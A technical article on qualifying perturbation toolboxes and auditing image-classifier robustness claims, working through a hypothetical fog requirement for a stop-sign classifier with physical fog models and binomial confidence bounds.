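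In aviation, DO-330 sets out how to qualify a software tool, which means gathering evidence that it does its job well enough for a particular use. It has five levels, from 1 (the strictest) to 5. Under DO-178C, the related standard for aircraft software, a tool that could fail to detect an error normally needs only level 5. For the most critical software, it needs level 4 if the company uses its results to justify skipping other checks. By that logic, a company that runs simulated fog tests in addition to flights in real fog needs less evidence about its toolbox than one that replaces the flights with simulated tests.

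For cars, part 8 of ISO 26262 assigns a tool a confidence level from 1 to 3. The level depends on whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce a fault or let one go undetected and, if so, how likely someone is to notice the malfunction. A tool at level 1 needs no qualification.

YAMLE's adaptation of the ImageNet-C code has both an obvious malfunction and one that is easy to miss. Its frost function stops with an error on large pictures. Its motion blur looks plausible, but the streaks run mostly up and down, and a tester who wanted sideways blur could complete the whole test without noticing.

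ISO 26262 recognises four ways to qualify a tool: a record of successful use, an assessment of how its makers developed it, tests of the tool itself, and development according to a safety standard. To show successful use, a company would need evidence from comparable uses of the same version, including a record of the malfunctions users encountered. Download counts are not enough. Few volunteer projects develop their code to a safety standard, so testing the tool is probably the most realistic route.

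An open-source project could make that route much easier by supplying:

- a fixed release that names the exact version of every other library it needs
- a formula for each perturbation, with units and the permitted range of settings
- tests with known answers, which users can run on their own computers
- a public list of known faults for each version

Some of the tests can be simple. If a noise function with σ = 0.18 runs on a large, uniformly mid-grey picture, the result should have a standard deviation of about 0.179, slightly below 0.18 because the function cuts off values outside the range from 0 to 1. A motion blur function turns a single white dot on a black picture into a streak whose length and direction anyone can measure. A few dozen runs of this test would reveal the error in YAMLE's function.

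Kitware comes closest to supplying such a package, with automated tests and checks of parameter ranges for NRTK, although it advises against using the toolkit for regulatory certification. Even a complete package would not qualify the tool for every user, because qualification applies to a tool in a particular use. The company using the tool still has to run the tests on its own computers and explain how it would notice a malfunction. The reasoning in DO-330 and ISO 26262 applies easily to perturbation toolboxes, although neither standard was written for them.

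### What audit researchers want on file

Owotogbe and colleagues searched the literature for what they call meta-requirements, which apply to the audit rather than the AI system. For example, an audit should state which version of a testing tool it used. From 2,890 search results they kept 74 studies, from which they derived 43 meta-requirements. In July and August 2026 they asked practitioners to rate each one from 1 to 5.

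The researchers kept answers from 128 people, who agreed or strongly agreed in 81.2% of their ratings. For 41 of the 43 requirements, at least three quarters of them agreed. Their comments led the researchers to add a requirement on components from outside suppliers, but nobody has rated it.

These figures are less authoritative than they look. About 40% of the respondents had less than a year of experience in assessing or auditing robustness, and 57% were between 18 and 24 years old. Only 42 of the 128 said they had taken part in AI robustness auditing or assessment. Statements such as "check the quality of the data" are also hard to disagree with. The literature search required words such as "interview" or "survey", so it may have missed technical work on robustness. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and also note that nobody has yet tested whether the list improves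 a real audit. The list is best used as a well-researched checklist.

The study concludes that robustness testing tools are "insufficient on their own" for an audit. An audit also needs one record that connects their scores to the claim. Owotogbe and colleagues list what the record should link together, shown here with invented examples for a camera:

| Part of the record | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim and scope | The classifier alone, without the braking system, recognises parked cars in daylight |
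| Test configuration | Blur strengths, image size, random seed and test pictures |
| System versions | The exact model file and the code that prepares its pictures |
| Supporting evidence | The answer for every picture, with samples of the blurred ones |
| Findings | Accuracy falls sharply beyond a certain blur |
| Mitigation status | The developer is retraining the model on blurred pictures |
| Retesting | The same test on the retrained model |
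| Reassessment | A change of lens supplier leads to a new test |

Owotogbe and colleagues want an audit to begin with a clearly defined claim rather than with whichever test is available. A company that starts with a toolbox tends to end up with a claim about only the corruptions in that toolbox.

Other requirements would also change how an auditor treats a perturbation score. The audit should disclose who chose and paid the auditor, whether the auditor helped build the system, and what the auditor could inspect. An auditor who can only send pictures to the classifier and read its answers cannot run gradient-based attacks, and must narrow the conclusion to reflect that. The auditor must also narrow the conclusion if money or computing time ran out before all the planned tests were complete.

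Training a classifier on foggy pictures to fix a weakness does not by itself show that the weakness has gone. The auditor should compare results from before and after the training, and check that nothing else has become worse. A classifier might gain ten points of accuracy in fog and lose two in clear weather, which could make it worse overall on a route with little fog.

The added requirement on outside suppliers matters particularly for image classifiers because many developers start from a large network that another company has trained. They may not know whether the supplier trained it on blurred or noisy pictures. Owotogbe and colleagues ask auditors to identify such components, assess how a change in them could affect the system, and state how limited access weakens the audit's conclusion.

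An audit result also goes out of date. The researchers recommend a new assessment at planned intervals and after important changes to the model, the data or the operating conditions. One respondent warned against repeating everything after each minor update, and the researchers agree that the effort should match the risk. For instance, a new lens could invalidate every blur result, but a new dashboard colour wouldn't affect them.

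### Common tests and tailored tests

If each company tailors its test to its own claim and chooses its own simulated fog, a regulator cannot tell whether one company's 92% is better than another's 88%. Hendrycks and Dietterich standardized the corruptions in ImageNet-C partly to prevent selective reporting. A common public test at least makes claims comparable, and makes it harder for a company to choose conditions that avoid its model's weaknesses.

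In the survey by Owotogbe and colleagues, 83% of practitioners agreed that audits should use standard robustness metrics, but 11% disagreed, the largest share for any of the 43 requirements. Standard tools received the lowest average rating, 3.90 out of 5, although 78% agreed with using them. Support was higher, at 86%, for adapting the assessment to the field of use. One respondent argued that standards should make results comparable without hindering new test methods.

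The researchers try to satisfy both sides by recommending that standards and certification bodies set common rules for how to define a claim, the minimum evidence for it, the auditor's competence and the form of the report. The test, metric and threshold can then vary with the product and its risks, as long as the company justifies its choice. This is sensible, but a company that wants an easy test can usually find a technical reason for one, and only an auditor who understands both the product and the toolbox is likely to notice.

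Requiring a public test alongside the tailored one would make such choices easier to spot and add little computation. Running 5,000 pictures through the 75 conditions of ImageNet-C takes 375,000 classifications, or just over six minutes at 1,000 a second. An auditor who sees a classifier do badly on the public fog test and very well on the company's own has a reason to examine how the company chose the fog for its test. If the classifier does well on the public test but badly on pictures that match the product's operating conditions, the result on those pictures should decide whether it meets the requirement.

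## A worked audit of one safety requirement

This example uses an invented requirement and test result. In fog with 50 metres' visibility, a self-driving car's traffic-sign classifier must misread at most 1 in 1,000 stop signs at a distance of 30 metres, and the developer must show this with 95% confidence. The developer submits a toolbox test in which the classifier read 2,999 of 3,000 images correctly under "fog, severity 3". The observed error rate is 0.033%, a third of the limit. An auditor would first ask how the toolbox's fog compares with the fog in the requirement.

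### A cloud without a distance

ImageNet-C makes fog by laying a random cloud pattern over the picture. In YAMLE's version of the code, the program sets the corners of a square, gives each midpoint the average of its neighbours plus a random amount, and repeats this on smaller and smaller squares. The result is a grey texture P with values from 0 to 1. The program adds it to the picture x and scales the sum back down:

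x′ = (x + cP) · m / (m + c)

Here c is the strength of the fog and m is the brightest value in the picture. Two neighbouring points on a sign lie under almost the same part of the cloud, so the difference in brightness between them shrinks to m / (m + c) of its original size. If the brightest value is 1, the sign keeps this much of its contrast:

| Image width | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 | Severity 5 |
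|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels or fewer | 83% | 67% | 57% | 50% | 40% |
| 64 pixels | 71% | 59% | 50% | 40% | 33% |
| 65 pixels or more | 40% | 33% | 29% | 29% | 25% |

The formula contains no distance, so a sign 5 metres away and a tree 100 metres away fade equally. The loss of contrast also depends on the picture's brightest value. If that value is only 0.6 in a large picture, severity 3 leaves 19% of the contrast instead of 29%. Where the cloud is thinnest, the scaling darkens a white letter to 29% of its brightness, whereas real daytime fog would leave it bright.

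YAMLE's fog function works only on images whose width is a power of two. It stops with an error at 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, so suppose the developer used 256.

### Fog that thickens with distance

Physical simulations commonly use a different formula, given for example in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026):

I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

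Like DeepCert's haze, this model mixes the clear picture, J, with the brightness of the fog, A. But here the share of the object's light that gets through, t, falls as the distance, d, or the density of the fog, β, increases.

Visibility is the distance at which an object's contrast drops to a set threshold. With a threshold of 2%, visibility is 3.912/β, because exp(−3.912) is 0.02. A visibility of 50 metres therefore means a β of about 0.078 per metre, and at 30 metres

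t = exp(−0.078 × 30) ≈ 0.10

so the sign keeps about 10% of its contrast. Suppose its letters have a brightness of 0.8, its red face 0.3 and the fog 0.9. Using the more exact value of 0.096 for t:

letters = 0.8 × 0.096 + 0.9 × 0.904 = 0.890

face = 0.3 × 0.096 + 0.9 × 0.904 = 0.842

The letters and the face are about 128 grey levels apart in clear air, 12 apart in this fog, and 36 apart at severity 3 in the developer's test.

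At 30 metres, severity 3 removes as much contrast as real fog with a visibility of 94 metres. For a sign at 60 metres, the same loss would correspond to a visibility of 187 metres, so severity 3 doesn't represent any single visibility. Even severity 5 matches a visibility of only 85 metres at the required distance. A tester could reduce the contrast to 10% by raising c to about 9.5, more than three times the strongest standard setting. But the cloud's light and dark patches would then span 90% of the brightness range and obscure the sign, so for this requirement it is easier to replace the fog function than to calibrate it.

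### Which 50 metres?

The requirement also doesn't specify which of two common visibility thresholds applies. *Meteorological Visibility*, from the international lighthouse organisation IALA, gives 2% for ideal conditions and 5% for practical observation. According to the Met Office's *How we measure visibility*, weather stations use sensors that report the distance at which a beam of light falls to 5% of its original strength.

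With the 5% threshold, visibility is 2.996/β, so a visibility of 50 metres gives a β of 0.060. *FogDrive* (Panwar, Varshney and Patil, 2026) uses this value for the densest fog in its simulated driving data set. Fog of this density would leave the stop sign with 17% of its contrast, or 21 grey levels instead of the 12 left under the 2% threshold. A developer and an auditor could therefore both write "50 metres" and test in fog of different densities. The rest of this example uses the stricter 2% threshold.

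The physical formula is also limited because it normally gives the fog a single brightness, an assumption that *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data* (2017) describes as generally valid only by day. At night, headlights and street lamps light the fog unevenly, so either the requirement should cover only daytime or the test needs another model.

The tester has to add camera noise after the fog, as with simulated blur. The fog formula would shrink noise of 3 grey levels in the clear photograph to 0.3, but 3 levels matter when the letters differ from their background by only 12 levels.

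Photographs of real fog would avoid these problems, but the fog's density is seldom measured. *Context-aware Bayesian Fusion for Multimodal Object Detection* (2026) uses simulated fog at 30, 50 and 75 metres partly because real data sets typically lack visibility labels. A fog chamber doesn't automatically solve this. *From Fog Chamber to Aircraft Window* (2026) photographed scenes through 114 millimetres of artificial fog but did not estimate the fog's β because it lacked independent calibration. To match 30 metres of road fog, 114 millimetres of fog would have to be about 263 times as dense.

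### One error in 3,000

Suppose for now that the fog was right and the 3,000 images were independent, like separate draws from all the stop signs the car will meet. If the true error rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no errors in n images would be 0.999ⁿ. A test without errors shows the requirement with 95% confidence once this chance is 5% or less:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 = 2,994.2

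The developer therefore needs 2,995 images and no errors. The classifier made one error, so the auditor has to find the highest error rate u that would still produce at most one error in 3,000 images 5% of the time:

(1 − u)³⁰⁰⁰ + 3,000u(1 − u)²⁹⁹⁹ = 0.05

The solution, called the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, is about 0.16%. Because this bound is above 0.1%, the result does not show that the classifier meets the requirement. It also does not show that the classifier fails it.

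The choice of formula can change the result from a fail to a pass. A common textbook shortcut adds 1.645 standard errors to the measured rate, which gives 0.088% and an apparent pass, but it is unreliable when errors are this rare. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, recommend the exact binomial test, which is equivalent to the calculation above. They also warn against the Agresti–Coull approximation, but their example confuses evidence that an error rate is above a limit with evidence that it is below. For the stop signs, the Agresti–Coull interval gives the same 0.16% as the exact method.

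A developer can allow for an occasional error by planning a larger test. *Available Guardrails* (2026) shows how to calculate in advance how likely a classifier is to pass, given its true error rate. Applied to the stop signs, the method gives:

| Errors allowed | Images needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 | Chance of passing if it is 5 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 74% | 22% |
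| 1 | About 4,740 | 92% | 31% |
| 5 | About 10,510 | 99.9% | 57% |

A classifier with half the permitted error rate would fail the smallest test almost four times out of five. The developer needs either a much better classifier than required or a much larger test.

The developer also has to choose the size of the test beforehand. Adding 1,747 images after the first error, and declaring success if they produce no more errors, would give a classifier exactly at the limit a second chance to pass. Its overall chance of passing would rise from 5% to about 7.6%.

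Trying several models has a similar effect. *ShiftGuard* (2026), which concerns classifiers that may decline to answer, corrects for 315 candidate rules by dividing the permitted 5% chance of a false pass by 315. If the stop-sign developer tested ten versions of the model and submitted the best, dividing by ten in the same way would raise the number of images the model must classify without error from 2,995 to 5,296. Alternatively, the developer could choose a version using one set of images and test it on a fresh set.

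### Six hundred photographs

The auditor then finds in the test log that the 3,000 images came from 600 photographs, each used five times with a different random cloud. This changes the result more than the single error did.

A sign may be hard to read because it is faded, tilted or half behind a branch. If the classifier misreads it under one cloud, it will probably misread it under the others, so the four extra copies add little information about other signs. Suppose the classifier misreads 1 sign in 300 in this fog, more than three times the limit, and misreads those same signs under every cloud. A test with 3,000 separate photographs would have about 1 chance in 22,000 of producing no errors. With 600 photographs, the chance is 13%, however many clouds the tester adds to each.

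The cautious calculation counts photographs instead of images. One of the 600 photographs had at least one misread copy, which gives an upper bound of about 0.8%, eight times the limit. This calculation would be right if the classifier always gave the same answer for all five copies of a photograph. If its answers depended partly on the cloud, the true bound would be somewhat lower, but the developer would have to show by how much.

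Mu and Lim define robustness as the probability that the classifier is right on a random perturbation of a random image. Their paper deals with small pixel changes, but the definition also works for fog. It suggests a better design, in which the tester can take 2,995 separate photographs and apply a single random fog to each.

Mu and Lim also offer a way to use many copies of each image. They first test whether the error rate among one image's copies is below a limit κ, with a chance α of a wrong conclusion, and then combine the images:

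accuracy > (1 − κ)(S − α) / (1 + α)

S is the share of photographs that pass. Even if every photograph passes, κ and α must each be about 1 in 3,000 for this bound to reach 99.9%. Each photograph would then need about 24,000 foggy copies, all classified correctly. The developer would still need thousands of photographs, because S is estimated from a sample. Testing only one foggy copy of each photograph takes far less computation.

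Video has the same problem. FogDrive contains 132,996 frames, but they come from 666 scenes of 20 seconds each in six simulated towns. It labels only vehicles, so testing a stop-sign classifier on it would require new labels. *SafeRestore* (2026), a paper on restoring industrial images, warns that crops from related images do not automatically satisfy the statistical model behind the Clopper–Pearson bound. For stop signs, the tester should count separate signs in separate places and record each location so that an auditor can check.

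### An average that passes

Suppose the developer had instead run all 75 conditions of ImageNet-C on 3,000 stop-sign photographs and reported one average:

| Condition | Classifications | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, severity 5 | 3,000 | 150 | 5% |
| The other 74 conditions | 222,000 | 44 | 0.02% |
| All conditions | 225,000 | 194 | 0.086% |

The average is below 0.1%, although the classifier misreads one sign in 20 in the heaviest fog. Treating all 225,000 classifications as independent gives an upper bound of 0.097%, so the developer could claim to have met the limit with 95% confidence. But that bound applies to a mixture of noise, blur, frost and compression that no car will ever meet in those proportions.

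ResNet50's mean corruption error (mCE) in Hendrycks and Dietterich's table averages corruption errors that range from 57% for brightness to 89% for glass blur. The auditor needs the error count for the condition named in the requirement, and that count has to meet the requirement on its own.

### The photographs under the fog

Even 4,740 separate photographs with the correct fog would not be enough if they didn't show the sign as it would appear in the car's camera at 30 metres. A camera like those simulated in FogDrive, with 1,280 pixels across a 100-degree view, would show a 75-centimetre stop sign at that distance as about 13 pixels wide. A sharp close-up that fills a 256-pixel image is much easier to read, and adding fog doesn't make it resemble a distant sign. The photographs should come from the car's own camera, taken at a measured 30 metres from the sign.

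The test photographs also have to represent the signs on the car's routes, including old and partly hidden ones, because the upper bound applies only to signs drawn from the same population as the test. *ShiftGuard* states this limit for its own bounds, which give no guarantee under arbitrary changes in the data. A developer whose photographs all came from one city would need a reason to extend the result to another.

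Fog this thick may also fail to preserve the label. The letters differ in brightness from the sign's face by about 6%, close to the practical threshold of visibility, so even people may be unable to read some signs, although they may still recognise them by shape and colour. Removing 60 such pictures from 3,000 would leave 2% of the cases untested, 20 times the permitted error rate.

If the classifier is allowed to return "unsure" instead of a reading, the requirement has to specify whether that counts as a misreading. If "unsure" doesn't count, the classifier must have given a reading for all 2,995 error-free photographs. If it returned "unsure" on 40% of foggy signs, the developer would need about 5,000 photographs, and separate evidence that the car responds safely to "unsure" results.

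The audit record also has to name the versions of the model and the fog code, and the people who chose the photographs and ran the test.

### From a misread sign to a missed stop

Whether a later frame can correct a misreading depends on the car's speed. A car that takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 30 metres to stop from 50 km/h. If it misreads the sign at 30 metres, it has no distance left to correct the mistake. At 30 km/h it needs only 14 metres to stop, which leaves almost two seconds for further readings. The fog also matters less at 14 metres, where the sign keeps a third of its contrast.

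Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through a similar problem for an aircraft that must recognise "No Entry" signs while taxiing. The aircraft's system confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least six of 12 successive images. The safety target allows 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations. Pai calculates that a miss rate of 10% per image would meet this target if misses were independent from one image to the next. The system would then miss about 1 sign in 20,000.

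But successive images of one sign look alike. If the network missed the same signs in all 12 images, the system would miss 10% of signs, 500 times the target. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, so he uses the calculation only to set requirements and says that engineers must verify them with data that preserve the real dependence between images. Such a test would naturally count each approach to a sign as one trial. Verifying his target with 95% confidence would take nearly 15,000 independent approaches without a miss.

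The kind of error also matters. A car that reads a stop sign as "give way" will probably slow down, while one that reads it as a speed limit may not. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that records that count failures without stating their type can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously. The stop-sign log should therefore record what each wrong answer was, along with the software version and the conditions.

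Fog can cause this hazard even when nothing in the car has failed. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, so the developer would also need ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but not well enough. According to Salako and Muhammad, ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both standards to AI.

### The claim that the result supports

If the developer drew the 600 photographs at random and had not used them to choose the model, the submitted result supports this claim:

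*With 95% confidence, the tested version of the classifier misreads fewer than 0.8% of stop signs in photographs like those in the test, after the stated version of the fog function has altered them at severity 3 and a width of 256 pixels.*

This claim mentions neither 50 metres' visibility nor 30 metres' distance, and its limit is eight times too high. It may still be useful to the developer, who now knows that the classifier copes with moderate loss of contrast and is worth testing further. To support the full requirement, the developer would need more evidence:

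| Gap | Evidence that would fill it |
|---|---|
| Wording | A requirement that specifies daytime, the 2% threshold and which answers count as misreadings |
| Photographs | About 4,740 different stop signs, photographed at 30 metres with the car's camera and kept out of training |
| Fog | One simulated fog per photograph with a β of 0.078, followed by realistic camera noise |
| Result | At most one misreading, in a test whose size the developer fixed in advance |
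| Realism | Some of the same signs photographed in real fog beside a visibility sensor, with the classifier's answers compared |
| Effect on the car | Complete approaches to stop signs, in simulation and on a test track |

The real-fog comparison could use far fewer signs than the main test, but it would then support a weaker statistical claim. If the classifier read 300 signs in real fog without an error, the upper bound on its error rate would be about 1%, ten times the limit. That would be enough to expose a badly unrealistic simulation but not to prove the required rate. Proving that rate in real fog alone would take 2,995 different signs, all photographed in 50-metre visibility and all read correctly.
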